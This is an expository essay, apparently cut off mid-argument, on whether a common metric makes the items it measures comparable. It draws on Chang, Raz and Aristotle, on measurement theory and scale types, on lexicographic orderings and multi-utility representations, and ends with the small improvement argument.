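# Whether a Common Metric Makes the Items It Measures Comparable

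## The question and its terms

A common metric is a single rule that assigns a number to every item in a collection. Economists assign utilities to outcomes, and statisticians assign development scores to countries. For an everyday example, suppose a woman rates the pleasures of her week from 0 to 10. She gives a 7 to a slow, three-hour afternoon lying in the sun. She also gives a 7 to the moment she heard some long-awaited good news, a jolt of joy that faded within minutes. The question is what she, or anyone else, can conclude about these two quite different pleasures from their equal scores.

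Someone who rates two pleasures 7 has at least given the same answer twice. She probably means something stronger, perhaps that the pleasures were equally intense, or that they contributed equally to making her week good. These claims differ, since a minute of joy can be more intense than an afternoon in the sun and still add less to the week. The rating is 7 on either reading, so we cannot tell from the number alone which reading is right.

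Philosophers of value have mostly asked the reverse question, whether people can compare things that have no common measure. The vocabulary they have developed is useful here, even though they do not all use it in the same way.

### Scores, measures and respects

The woman's 7 is a score, meaning the number an item gets under a common metric, regardless of what that number shows. Scores are easy to produce: we can score anything by counting the letters in its English name, which gives both the number four and the colour blue a 4.

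A measure is an assignment of scores that matches how items really rank in some respect, whether ranking higher means having more of something or being better. If s(x) is the score of x, then s(x) > s(y) if and only if x ranks above y in that respect. A tape measure meets this condition for the length of planks. Price does not meet it for the quality of wine if even one expensive bottle is worse than a cheaper one. It is still an open question whether the woman's ratings are a measure, and of what.

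The covering value of a comparison is the respect in which someone compares two things. The term comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Her *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, illustrates it with a piano competition in which a judge must award first prize to Anastice or Beatrice for musical talent. If Beatrice is the better musician overall, the judge cannot justify choosing Anastice for her more delightful phrasing. Phrasing contributes to musical talent, but musical talent is the covering value. If the judge marked both pianists out of ten for phrasing and awarded the prize on those marks, Beatrice could still object, even if the marks were accurate.

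Two items are comparable in a given respect if some positive relation holds between them in that respect. "Better", "worse" and "equally good" are positive relations because they describe how the items stand to each other, whereas "not better than" only rules a relation out. Chang believes there is a fourth positive relation, "on a par", which other philosophers dispute. The respect is part of the claim. A stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or weight. Even chalk and cheese, often cited as impossible to compare, are comparable in taste. As Chang points out in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* (2015), cheese tastes better. Almost any two things are comparable in some respect, so calling them comparable without naming the respect tells the reader very little.

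Things described by the same word may not be comparable in the respect it seems to name. Aristotle observes in *Physics* that a pen, a wine and the highest note of a scale are all "sharp", but nobody can say which is sharpest because the word means something different for each. The highest note can be compared with the note next to it, because "sharp" means the same thing for both. Elena Comay del Junco, writing on Aristotle, makes the same point with a knife and a musical note. A rater could still give the pen, the wine and the note 7 out of 10 each for sharpness. Drawing conclusions from the woman's ratings therefore requires asking whether "pleasant" means the same thing for the afternoon as it does for the news.

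Two items are incomparable in some respect when that respect applies to both but no positive relation holds between them. Hard choices are the usual candidates. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither life seems better, and they do not seem exactly equal either. The same careers may be easy to compare for financial security. Incomparability in this sense differs from vagueness. "Happy" is vague, so it may be neither true nor false that Mary is happier than John. Chang's 1997 definition counted such cases as incomparable, but Chang's 2015 chapter reserves the term for cases where every positive relation definitely fails to hold.

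Sometimes the respect in which two items are compared does not apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of the number four and the colour blue with respect to their tastiness. Neither has a taste, so a comparison can neither succeed nor fail, and the two are noncomparable in that respect rather than incomparable. The border between the two conditions is less clear than this example suggests. In 2015 Chang judged cheese tastier than chalk, but in 1997 Chang had written that gustatory pleasure does not cover chalk and cheddar.

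The last term, "commensurable", is the most demanding. Two items are commensurable if one cardinal unit measures both, so that people can say how much better one is as well as which is better. A cardinal unit, such as the metre, lets people state the size of a difference. For example, a three-metre plank is one metre longer than a two-metre plank.

Usage of "incommensurable" varies considerably. Raz treats it as a synonym for "incomparable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls two items incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, though its earlier entry, *Incommensurable Values* (2007, last revised in 2021), recommended reserving the word for the lack of a cardinal scale. Chang also reserves it for that, and the word's history supports this older usage.

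### From no common unit to no comparison

The term "commensurable" goes back to Greek geometry, where two lengths are commensurable if some smaller length fits into each of them a whole number of times. The Pythagoreans found that the side and the diagonal of a square have no such length in common. Suppose they did, and take the largest one. It fits n times into the side and m times into the diagonal, where m and n share no factor greater than 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, m² = 2n², so m is even. Writing m = 2k gives n² = 2k², so n is even too. Then m and n share a factor of 2, which contradicts the assumption.

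Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, repeats the legend that the gods, or else his fellow Pythagoreans, drowned Hippasus of Metapontum for revealing that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Historians still argue over how much the result troubled the school. The real numbers later removed the difficulty by giving both lengths a place on one scale. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, or about 1.414. The Greeks lacked the numbers for this scale, but the lengths had it in common all along. Even without those numbers, people could see that the diagonal is longer than the side, so they could rank the items without a common unit even in the example that gave incommensurability its name.

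Aristotle extended the idea from lengths to goods. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that all things people exchange must be "somehow comparable", because a builder and a shoemaker can trade fairly only if a house can be equated with some quantity of shoes. Money is the common measure, so if a house is worth five minae and a bed one mina, five beds equal a house. But Aristotle adds that things that differ so much cannot truly become commensurate, only "sufficiently" so with reference to demand.

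Peacock (2016), in *Aristotle on justice in exchange*, reads this as commensurability by stipulation. On his reading, beds and houses are commensurable only because people explicitly agree on a currency as the unit. Scholars disagree about whether the real measure in the passage is need or the currency itself, and according to Peacock many think Aristotle ultimately settles on need. Whichever the measure is, it gives the builder and the bed-maker a fair rate of exchange, but no reason to think that five beds provide as much shelter as a house.

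People easily move from thinking that some goods have no common unit to thinking that nobody can compare them. Chang finds this inference in H. L. A. Hart, Elizabeth Anderson and Fred D'Agostino, among others. If two values do not fit on a single scale, the reasoning goes, a choice between them cannot rest on a comparison of their merits, and people must rely on something else, such as practical wisdom.

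The step fails because a ranking needs no unit. Ranking two things means saying which comes first, and a unit is needed only to say by how much. Giving an annual bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than spending it on a new car, even if there is no unit for the value of both. Nobody has a unit for justice and mercy either, but justice may be better than mercy for securing a legitimate state and worse for being godly. In 1997 Chang called the point a platitude of economics and measurement theory, and remarked that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Some comparisons are also partly precise. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian, and perhaps for the second pair they can give only a rough range for how much better one is.

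Not everyone accepts this. Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, rejects the distinction between the incommensurable and the incomparable, and holds that nothing can be one without being the other. Reiff asks how anybody could rank two values without a common scale, and examines two proposals:

- **Lexical priority.** One value comes before another as A comes before B in a dictionary, so that no quantity of the lesser value makes up for a loss of the greater. John Rawls ranked basic liberties above equality of opportunity in this way. Reiff grants that people can apply such a rule without a scale. But somebody must first decide which value has priority, and if they decide by comparing the two, Reiff argues, they have measured both against something.
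- **Infinite superiority.** One value is infinitely more valuable than another. Reiff's reply is to ask in terms of what. Any answer names a reference value, and with a reference value, on this view, comes a common scale.

Both replies infer a common scale from a respect of comparison. Chang would agree that every comparison needs such a respect, which Chang calls a covering value and Reiff calls a reference value. But naming the respect does not produce units. The gift to Oxfam beats the car in moral goodness, yet this gives us no unit of moral goodness. If a "common scale" is only an ordered list, then everything Chang ranks is on one, and the disagreement is only verbal. But Reiff needs more than a list, because the paper's larger argument is that on a common scale a big enough package of other goods could, in most cases, make up for the loss of any one good. That requires goods to come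 in amounts that people can add together, and Reiff does not show that every ranking supplies such amounts.

An older argument, in Aristotle's *Politics*, holds that goods without a common unit cannot be compared. Aristotle is discussing whether tall or rich men have a claim to office. If a certain amount of height were better than a certain amount of virtue, he argues, then some other amount of height would be exactly equal to it, and all goods would be commensurable. He considers this absurd and concludes that no such comparison is possible. The argument has some force where people can adjust the amounts until they are equal in value. But it assumes that a point of exact equality always exists, which believers in parity deny, and it does not apply to cases like the piano competition, where the judge has two pianists and no quantity to adjust. So the lack of a common unit does not show that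 two things are incomparable, although some may be incomparable for other reasons.

### From a common metric to a comparison

The converse question is whether a common metric shows that the items it measures are comparable. It plainly does not if any rule that assigns numbers counts as a metric. The number four and the colour blue both score 4 for the letters in their names, but this does not make them comparable in taste. The rule only allows a comparison of the lengths of their names.

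A shared unit of value is at the opposite extreme from letter-counting. If somebody could state in the same unit how good the afternoon in the sun was and how good the news was, the larger number would mean the better pleasure, and it is hard to see what else the comparison would need. Chang treats this as close to a matter of definition, because being commensurable is one way of being comparable, and so "commensurability entails comparability".

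The woman's two 7s lie somewhere in between. Unlike a letter count, they were an attempt to report something real, but nobody has shown that the points on her scale are units of anything. She could strengthen her position by arguing that pleasure is all that counts. This would be a form of value monism, the view that there is only one basic value, and Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism is the classic case. If pleasure is the only basic value, every difference between good things seems to be a difference in the amount of pleasure, and amounts of the same thing are surely always comparable.

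Chang's 1997 essay rejects this reasoning. It argues that value monism does not entail comparability, partly because a single value can vary in quality as well as in quantity. Its example is the two pleasures the woman rated, the luxurious one of lying in the sun and the sharp one of hearing much-anticipated good news.

So the same philosopher holds that a shared unit guarantees comparability and that a shared value does not. These claims are hard to reconcile if, as Bentham thought, pleasure comes in units. The afternoon and the news would then share both a value and a unit, so they would have to be comparable under the 2015 claim, even though they are the kind of pair that might not be under the 1997 claim. Either pleasure has no such unit, or units of pleasure don't measure how good a pleasure is, or one of the two claims must be rejected.

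## What a number on a scale says about the things it measures

Measurement theory studies when numbers can represent things and what we can then conclude about those things from the numbers. Much of it grew out of an argument about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee of physical scientists and psychologists to decide whether anyone can measure a sensation. The committee's final report used as its test case the sone scale, a scale of how loud a tone sounds to a listener, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. By 1940 the 19 members still disagreed. One argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until somebody explains what it is to add sensations, the way people add lengths by laying sticks end to end.

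Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement does not need addition. He defined it as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales by what people can do with their numbers. This definition is broad enough to include the numbers on football shirts, which only tell the players apart, and a count of the letters in a name. Any common metric is a measurement in this sense, so calling it one does not show that the items it measures are comparable.

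### The representation condition

Suppes and Zinnes's *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963) gives an account that belongs to what philosophers call the representational theory of measurement. On this account, measurement starts with things and the relations that hold between them without any numbers. For example, when two weights are placed on a balance, one pulls its side down. Somebody has measured the weights only if the numbers they assign reproduce that relation. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed the theory in the three volumes of *Foundations of Measurement*, the first of which appeared in 1971.

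When the relation is "at least as good as", the numbers must satisfy the representation condition:

u(a) ≥ u(b) if and only if a is at least as good as b.

Here u is a rule that gives every item a real number. Two items are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and a is better than b when a is at least as good as b but b is not at least as good as a.

The representation condition requires that one item score at least as high as another if and only if it is at least as good. Two items with equal scores must therefore be equally good, since each scores at least as high as the other. A slightly looser condition, that one item score higher if and only if it is better, would allow two incomparable items to share a score, because neither is better and neither scores higher. Only an assignment that meets the stricter condition measures how good the items are.

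A representation theorem is a proof that suitable numbers exist whenever the things themselves meet certain conditions. The classic example concerns quantities such as length, and Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace it to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901. Take a collection of rods. Anyone can lay two of them side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a new rod. Hölder's conditions include these:

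- Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other, and the ordering is transitive: if a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c.
- Joining longer rods to longer rods makes longer rods. If a is at least as long as b, and c as d, then a joined to c is at least as long as b joined to d.
- Enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will outstretch any longer one. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean condition.

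Given these conditions and a few others, we can assign positive numbers to rods so that longer rods get larger numbers and two joined rods get the sum of their numbers. If one value were infinitely superior to another, as in one of the cases Reiff considers, the Archimedean condition would fail for values, because no amount of the lesser value would match the greater.

A uniqueness theorem shows how much choice remains in assigning the numbers. For rods, we can choose only the unit. If we assign 1 to one rod, then a rod as long as three copies of it must get 3, and a rod must get ½ if two copies of it are as long as the first. We can bound the length of any other rod between fractions of this kind as closely as we like, so its number is fixed too. Switching from centimetres to inches multiplies all the numbers by the same constant and changes nothing else.

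### A measure needs a complete ordering

An ordering is complete if, of any two items, at least one is at least as good as the other. The representation condition guarantees this, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any items a and b, u(a) and u(b) are real numbers, so u(a) ≥ u(b) or u(b) ≥ u(a).
2. By the representation condition, a is at least as good as b, or b is at least as good as a.

Transitivity follows in the same way, because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers. The proof works for any respect of comparison, such as goodness, length or loudness.

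Measurement theorists start by assuming that items are comparable in the attribute being measured. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, treat it as basic that we can ask of any two objects which has more of the attribute, or whether they have it to the same degree. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that if neither of two items is better and they are not equally good, no scale can represent the values of both, not even one that records only their order.

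Anyone who claims to have measured how good two things are is already claiming that they are comparable, because the measure requires comparability and cannot create it. If the woman's two 7s measure pleasantness, the afternoon in the sun and the good news were equally pleasant before she rated them. If no positive relation holds between them, her ratings do not measure pleasantness, however sincere they are. Scores can still represent an incomplete ordering in a weaker way.

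A measure can still help people discover a comparison. A cook who cannot tell by hand which of two steaks is heavier can put them on a kitchen scale. Suppes and Zinnes call this pointer measurement, and the cook can rely on the pointer because somebody has checked that its readings match an independent measurement of mass. Suppes and Zinnes complain that behavioural scientists too often use instruments, such as mental tests, questionnaires and indices, that nobody has justified in this way. The woman's ratings also lack this justification, which would require another way to establish, at least in some cases, which of her pleasures was greater.

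### A complete ordering may have no measure

A complete ordering is necessary for a measure, but not sufficient. The standard counterexample, from a 1954 chapter by the economist Gérard Debreu, is a lexicographic ordering, in which one value has lexical priority over another. Suppose each option is a pair of real numbers, such as an amount of liberty and an amount of wealth. The option with more liberty is better, however small the margin, and wealth only breaks ties. This ordering is complete because any two different options differ in liberty or wealth.

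Yet no rule u that assigns one real number to each option can represent it. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) gives a general version of Debreu's argument. In the simplest case, suppose such a u exists.

1. For every real number r, the option (r, 1) is better than (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0). Between these two values lies an interval of numbers; call it I(r).
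2. If q is greater than r, then (q, 0) is better than (r, 1), so the whole of I(q) lies above the whole of I(r). No two of the intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals do not overlap, we can pick a different fraction from each.
4. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

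The trouble is that the second quantity has to break so many ties. Some Olympic medal tables are also lexicographic, ranking countries by gold medals and then by silver, but a measure is easy to find for them because medals come in whole numbers. If a country has g golds and s silvers, the score g + s/(s + 1) works because the silver term grows with each silver but never reaches 1.

A general theorem in *Foundations of Measurement* covers both cases. An order-preserving assignment of real numbers exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive and the collection contains a set of reference items that meets two conditions. The set must be countable, meaning that we could number its items 1, 2, 3 and so on, and whenever a is better than b, some reference item must lie between them or tie with one of them. The medal table has such a set, but the ordering of liberty and wealth does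 not.

Debreu also found the condition for u to be continuous, meaning that its values do not jump when the options change gradually. As Debreu (1983) states it in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, the set of all pairs in which the second option is at least as good as the first must be closed, which means roughly that a ranking cannot reverse at the limit. The lexicographic ordering fails this test too. Any amount of liberty, however small, with no wealth ranks above no liberty with one unit of wealth, but the ranking reverses when the liberty reaches zero.

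Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found confusion on this point in finance textbooks, including one that derived a utility function from comparability and transitivity alone. The counterexample also bears on Reiff's claim that nobody can rank values without a common scale. If a common scale is an assignment of real numbers, the ranking of liberty and wealth has no common scale, yet every pair of options in it is comparable.

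### Four kinds of scale

Some of what a scale's numbers seem to show may come from choices the measurer could have made differently. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different numbers for the same room, and both are correct. An admissible transformation is a change of numbers that keeps all the information the scale carries. A comparison is meaningful if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true, so a scale with fewer admissible transformations allows more meaningful comparisons.

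| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | Is a above b? | Is one gap larger than another? | Is a twice b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Interval | v = αu + β, with α > 0 | Temperature in °C | Meaningful | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Ratio | v = αu, with α > 0 | Length | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
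| Absolute | v = u only | Counting | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Mohs's scale of hardness ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and gives topaz 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. The numbers 8, 9 and 40 would record the scratch tests just as well. So the scale shows that diamond is harder than corundum, but not that the step from corundum to diamond equals the step from topaz to corundum.

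On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, put zero at different temperatures. When the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C, the Celsius number doubles, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 °F to 68 °F, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. It is therefore not meaningful to call the second temperature "twice as hot", because the ratio depends on the scale. Equal differences remain equal on both scales. If the temperature rises again to 30 °C, or 86 °F, the second rise equals the first, at 10 degrees in Celsius and 18 in Fahrenheit.

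The same is true of dates. The year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, because calendars count from different starting points. But Stevens notes that one period of time can be double another.

A ratio scale has a fixed zero, and only its unit can be chosen freely. If one plank is twice as long as another in inches, it is also twice as long in centimetres. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale for temperature, with its zero at absolute zero. Our warmer day is about 293 kelvins and the cooler one about 283, so the warmer day is hotter by a factor of about 1.04. Physicists could make this comparison only after they had learned more about heat than the fact that it makes mercury rise in a tube.

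An absolute scale leaves no choice of unit or zero point. If there are seven people in a room, seven is the only correct count. Even a count of the letters in a word is on an absolute scale. A stronger scale type lets people say more about whatever the numbers measure, but it does not make the items comparable in other respects.

You can't tell a scale's type from its numbers alone. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 might be places in a race or quantities of apples. Suppes and Zinnes insist that we must also know which relations among the things the numbers represent, and which relations among the numbers represent them. Asking people for numbers of the right kind doesn't help much either. Stevens had listeners judge how many times louder one tone was than another, and classed the sone scale as a ratio scale on that basis. Narens and Luce object that intuition isn't enough to establish this, and that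 someone has to state conditions on the judgments that would yield a ratio scale, then test whether the judgments meet them. They also caution that no one fully understands when invariance under admissible transformations is an adequate test of meaningfulness, so the table is a guide to what the numbers support but may not be definitive.

### Which kind of scale "better than" has

If goodness had a ratio scale, people could say that one life or one government was twice as good as another. In *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, Rast (2024) argues that "better than" has no single scale type, because people use it to compare things in many different respects, and only some of these comparisons support more than a ranking.

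Some arguments on the other side come from language. The linguist Daniel Lassiter observes that people call one plan "much better" or "slightly better" than another. Such phrases seem to describe the size of a difference, which would require at least an interval scale. Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, goes further, noting that people also call one solution "ten times better" than another. If they sometimes mean this literally, it suggests a ratio scale. Soria-Ruiz proposes one that allows only round multiples, since "1.38 times better" sounds wrong.

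Rast has two replies. The first is that nobody can settle what goodness is like from how people talk. A ratio phrase like "twice as good" makes sense only if the relevant kind of goodness has ratios, and people's use of the phrase is not evidence that it does. The second is that a mere ranking can give these phrases a meaning. Suppose four phones rank a, b, c, d from best to worst, and the worst gets 1 point, the next 2, and so on up to 4. Phone a then has twice as many points as phone c, so a reviewer could call it twice as good. "Much better" could mean ahead by at least some fixed share of the places in the ranking. If the share is 0.3 and there are seven phones, the best is much better than the fifth because it leads by four places out of seven. The third leads the fifth by only two places, so it is better but not much better.

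The reply from rankings is clever but not very convincing as an account of what people mean. If a new phone comes out that ranks between b and c, phone a rises to 5 points while c stays at 2, so a becomes two and a half times as good as c, although neither phone has changed. Dividing every score by the number of phones, as Rast suggests for rankings of different sizes, does not change that ratio. Rast needs only to show that the phrases do not require a stronger scale, and the simpler reply is enough for that, since people said "twice as hot" about Celsius temperatures without giving Celsius a real zero.

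A more practical argument for an interval scale comes from decisions under risk. Suppose a person can take $800 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000, and that the utility of money to this person is its square root. The $800 has a utility of about 28.3. The gamble has an expected utility of half the square root of 2,000, or about 22.4, so the person should take the $800. If utility were only ordinal, squaring every number would be allowed, since it keeps the order. The certain option would then score 800 and the gamble 1,000, so the advice would be to take the gamble. Expected utility therefore needs at least an interval scale. Rast accepts this but denies that it shows goodness has such a scale, because a useful assumption is not necessarily true.

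The positive case rests on examples. Someone choosing bathroom tiles might consider their cost, how easy they are to replace and how they look. Cost is on a ratio scale. Looks may allow only a ranking with some ties, and nobody has shown that the gap in beauty between two tiles has a definite size. Likewise, one runner may be 1.38 times better than another if that means 1.38 times faster, but it is hard to know what calling democracy 1.38 times better than oligarchy could mean. A defender of cardinal value can answer that value may have rough magnitudes even where precise ones are absurd. "1.38 times as friendly" sounds silly even to people who think some of their friends are far friendlier than others. Rast's conclusion still stands as a claim about the burden of proof. Anyone who wants more than a ranking has to say what the extra information in the numbers represents in the case at hand.

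Rast admits that the view has a significant flaw. If cost has a ratio scale and looks can only be ranked, there is no straightforward way to combine them into an overall verdict without losing or inventing information. This makes overall comparisons harder to justify, but it does not affect comparisons in a single respect.

### Whether quantities come before their representation

Realists about quantity object to the representational theory. They hold that one rod can be twice as long as another even if nobody has compared them or invented numbers, and that measuring is a way to find out about a magnitude that already exists. They therefore think a theory of measurement should not begin with observed comparisons. A balance can stick or fail to register a very small difference. We then say that the reading is wrong, which suggests that "heavier" does not simply mean "pulls down the pan".

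Realists can add that numerical representations are too easy to find. Suppes and Zinnes concede that for any finite or countable collection of things, some system of numbers and numerical relations will have the same structure. They therefore require an "appropriately chosen" system, and admit that it is hard to say precisely which ones qualify. The choice matters even for length. We could replace each length x with 10 to the power x, and then multiply the numbers of two joined rods instead of adding them. A rod of length 1 would get 10, and a rod made from two copies of it would get 100. Both systems match the rods perfectly, but the longer rod's number is twice the shorter's in the first system and ten times the shorter's in the second. A realist will say that the longer rod is twice as long whichever system we use, so its being twice as long cannot consist in a fact about the numbers.

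Suppes and Zinnes reply to such questions by asking whether all the admissible assignments of numbers are linear transformations of one another, instead of how we know that certain intervals are "really" equal. A mathematician can prove or disprove that the assignments are related in this way. Their approach also makes sense of the rods. "Twice as long" means that two copies of the shorter rod, laid end to end, match the longer one, which is a claim that involves no numbers. Both systems represent that fact, each in its own way. The point about faulty balances is harder to answer, because a defender of the theory still has to explain what a faulty balance gets wrong.

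Comparability does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. If magnitudes exist before anyone represents them, so does their order, and a measure is complete only because that order is complete. Realism does matter in hard cases, because realists can hold that two pleasures have a definite order even if nobody will ever have a procedure for finding it. On their view, a failure to rank the afternoon and the news would be weak evidence that the two are incomparable.

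## Scores for items that cannot be ranked

A measure matches the real ordering in both directions, so it cannot exist where some pairs have no ranking. Scores can still tell us something about such a collection if they match the ordering in one direction. A rule u is a one-way representation if it meets two conditions:

- whenever a is better than b, u(a) > u(b);
- whenever a and b are equally good, u(a) = u(b).

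Economists call this a Richter–Peleg representation, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg. Neither condition covers pairs that cannot be ranked, so two such items may get different scores or the same score. If one item scores higher than another, it may therefore be better, or the two may be impossible to rank.

### Three flats

Suppose a tenant rates three flats for quiet and for light. Flat x gets 3 for quiet and 1 for light, written (3, 1). Flat y gets (1, 2) and flat z gets (2, 0). Suppose also that one flat is better than another if and only if it is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one. Then x is better than z, but y cannot be ranked against either because it is brighter and noisier than both.

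The "if" half of that rule is the Strong Pareto principle, which Hedden and Muñoz defend in *Dimensions of value* as the starting point for any account of how separate dimensions bear on overall value. The "only if" half is a strong assumption made for this example. It means there is no fact about how much extra light makes up for a given loss of quiet.

The tenant wants one number per flat, so she multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Here are four ways to do it:

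| Weight on quiet | Weight on light | x | y | z | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 6 | x, z, y |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | x, y, z |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | x and y tied, then z |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | y, x, z |

Every row puts x above z, which is the only real ranking. But the plain sum puts x above y, and tripling the weight on light puts y above x. Flat y can come first, second or last, or tie with x, depending entirely on the tenant's choice of weights. The same is true of any score that rises whenever one rating rises and the other does not fall, since, as *Extending Utility Representations of Partial Orders* points out, every such score produces a full ranking that contains the Pareto ranking.

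One-way scores are also easy to find for a finite collection. We can give each item one point for every item it is better than. If a is better than b, then a is better than b itself and everything b is better than, so a gets at least one more point than b. Flat x gets 1, and y and z get 0. According to Fishburn's *Ordinal measurement*, a countable collection has one-way scores if and only if no chain of "better than" comparisons leads from an item back to itself. An uncountable collection may have no such scores, as the lexicographic ordering of liberty and wealth shows.

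So a metric can agree with every true comparison in a collection and still add rankings that correspond to no true comparison. People usually check a new scoring rule by seeing whether it agrees with the clear cases, and all four of the tenant's rules would pass. Nolt's book *Incomparable Values* argues that values are often only partially ordered. Nolt counts summarising such data with a single linear index among the ways people hide incomparability from themselves.

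### Comparing only where the scores agree

One remedy is to keep several scoring rules and accept a comparison only when all of them agree. A family of functions is a multi-utility representation if

a is at least as good as b if and only if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in the family.

This is an "if and only if" condition, like the representation condition for a single measure, but it allows the ordering to be incomplete. If two functions rank a pair of items in opposite orders, neither item counts as at least as good as the other.

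The family has to contain enough functions, because a few rules may agree only because they are too similar. Suppose the tenant keeps only the plain sum and the rule that triples the weight on light. They disagree about x and y, as they should, but both put y above z, so she would wrongly conclude that y is better than z. The rule that triples the weight on quiet and the rule that triples the weight on light do work as a pair, because they agree only about x and z, the one real ranking.

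Provided that "at least as good as" is transitive and every item is at least as good as itself, there is always a family of functions such that one item is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every function. For each item b, define a function that gives 1 to everything at least as good as b and 0 to everything else. If a is at least as good as c, then by transitivity a gets a 1 wherever c does. Conversely, suppose a scores at least as high as c on every function. The function defined from c gives c a 1, so it must also give a 1 to a, so a is at least as good as c. The economists Özgür Evren and Efe Ok start from this fact in a 2011 paper on multi-utility representations, then ask the harder question of when the functions can be continuous. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) instead uses functions that may leave some items without a score.

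Economists first worked on this problem for choices under risk. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the standard axioms of expected utility theory because he doubted that people's preferences are complete or that they should have to be. He showed that some utility function still gives every preferred lottery a higher expected utility, although a higher expected utility does not guarantee that a lottery is preferred. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a result that holds in both directions. They kept transitivity, a continuity condition and the independence axiom, which holds that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare. They showed that preferences meeting these conditions can be represented by a set of utility functions, where one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected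 utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

This still allows many comparisons. Suppose the flats' two ratings are the utility functions, and a coin toss will give the tenant either x or y. Her expected ratings are 2 for quiet and 1.5 for light. Flat z has 2 for quiet and 0 for light, so the coin toss is better than z, even though y alone is not.

### A ratio scale with incomparable items

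Although the tenant's ratings could not be turned into one trustworthy number per flat, the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that serious measurement is possible even when some items are incomparable. In *Incomparability and measurement of value* (2006) and later papers, he takes the conditions for measuring length and drops the requirement that any two items can be ranked. The other axioms are close to Hölder's conditions for rods. "At least as good as" is still transitive, every item is at least as good as itself, and no item is infinitely better than another (the Archimedean condition). When we join three items together, the grouping makes no difference. Under the last axiom, monotonicity, a is at least as good as b if and only if a joined to c is at least as good as b joined to c.

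A vector, or ordered list of real numbers, instead of a single number, represents an item's value. One item is at least as good as another when every number in its list is at least as large as the corresponding number in the other's. Joining two items adds their lists entry by entry.

To see how this gives ratios, we can treat the pairs from the flats as amounts of two kinds of benefit. Joining x to a second copy of itself gives (6, 2), which is twice (3, 1). If we measure the second benefit in units half as large, x becomes (3, 2) and the double portion becomes (6, 4), which is still twice as much. So "twice as good" is meaningful here, as it is on any ratio scale. But x and y cannot be ranked, whatever units we choose. And although x is better than z, we cannot say how many times better, because no multiple of (2, 0) equals (3, 1). Rast describes the result as a potentially incomplete ratio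 scale.

Carlson (2011), in *Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability*, also drops the Archimedean condition. The theory then covers items that are infinitely better than others as well as items that cannot be ranked, and it still has representation and uniqueness theorems like those for length.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) takes a similar approach. It gives items values in a partially ordered vector space, whose members we can add together and multiply by numbers but cannot always rank. The real numbers are a special case in which we can rank any two values.

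Monotonicity is the most controversial of Carlson's axioms, because good things can interact. A glass of white wine may be better than a glass of red on its own but worse with a steak. However, additive measurement seems to need some version of the axiom, and defenders of single-number measures need one too, so relying on it is not a special weakness of theories that allow incomparable items.

Carlson and Chang mean different things by "measure", so Carlson's result only appears to contradict Chang's claim that commensurability entails comparability. Chang means measurement in one cardinal unit, which gives each item a single number, and any two numbers have an order. Carlson means assigning mathematical objects to the items in a collection so that the objects reproduce the items' ordering and the results of joining them, with little enough freedom in the assignment that ratios are meaningful.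 These objects can be lists of numbers, and two lists need not have an order. By Chang's definition x and y are therefore incommensurable, even though both are on Carlson's scale. Similarly, measuring well-being on a ratio scale does not settle whether any two lives are comparable, because that depends on whether each life gets one number or a list.

### The small improvement argument

The flats have no ranking because the example stipulates it. To show that real items can be like this, philosophers most often use the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces versions of it about preferences to the 1950s, when Leonard Savage hinted at one and R. Duncan Luce presented another that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Raz's choice between two careers is the standard example for value. In Chang's version, the improvement is a salary increase of ten dollars:

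1. The career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than the career as a lawyer.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is better than the original clarinet career.
3. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is not better than the law career.
4. So the original two careers are not equally good either.

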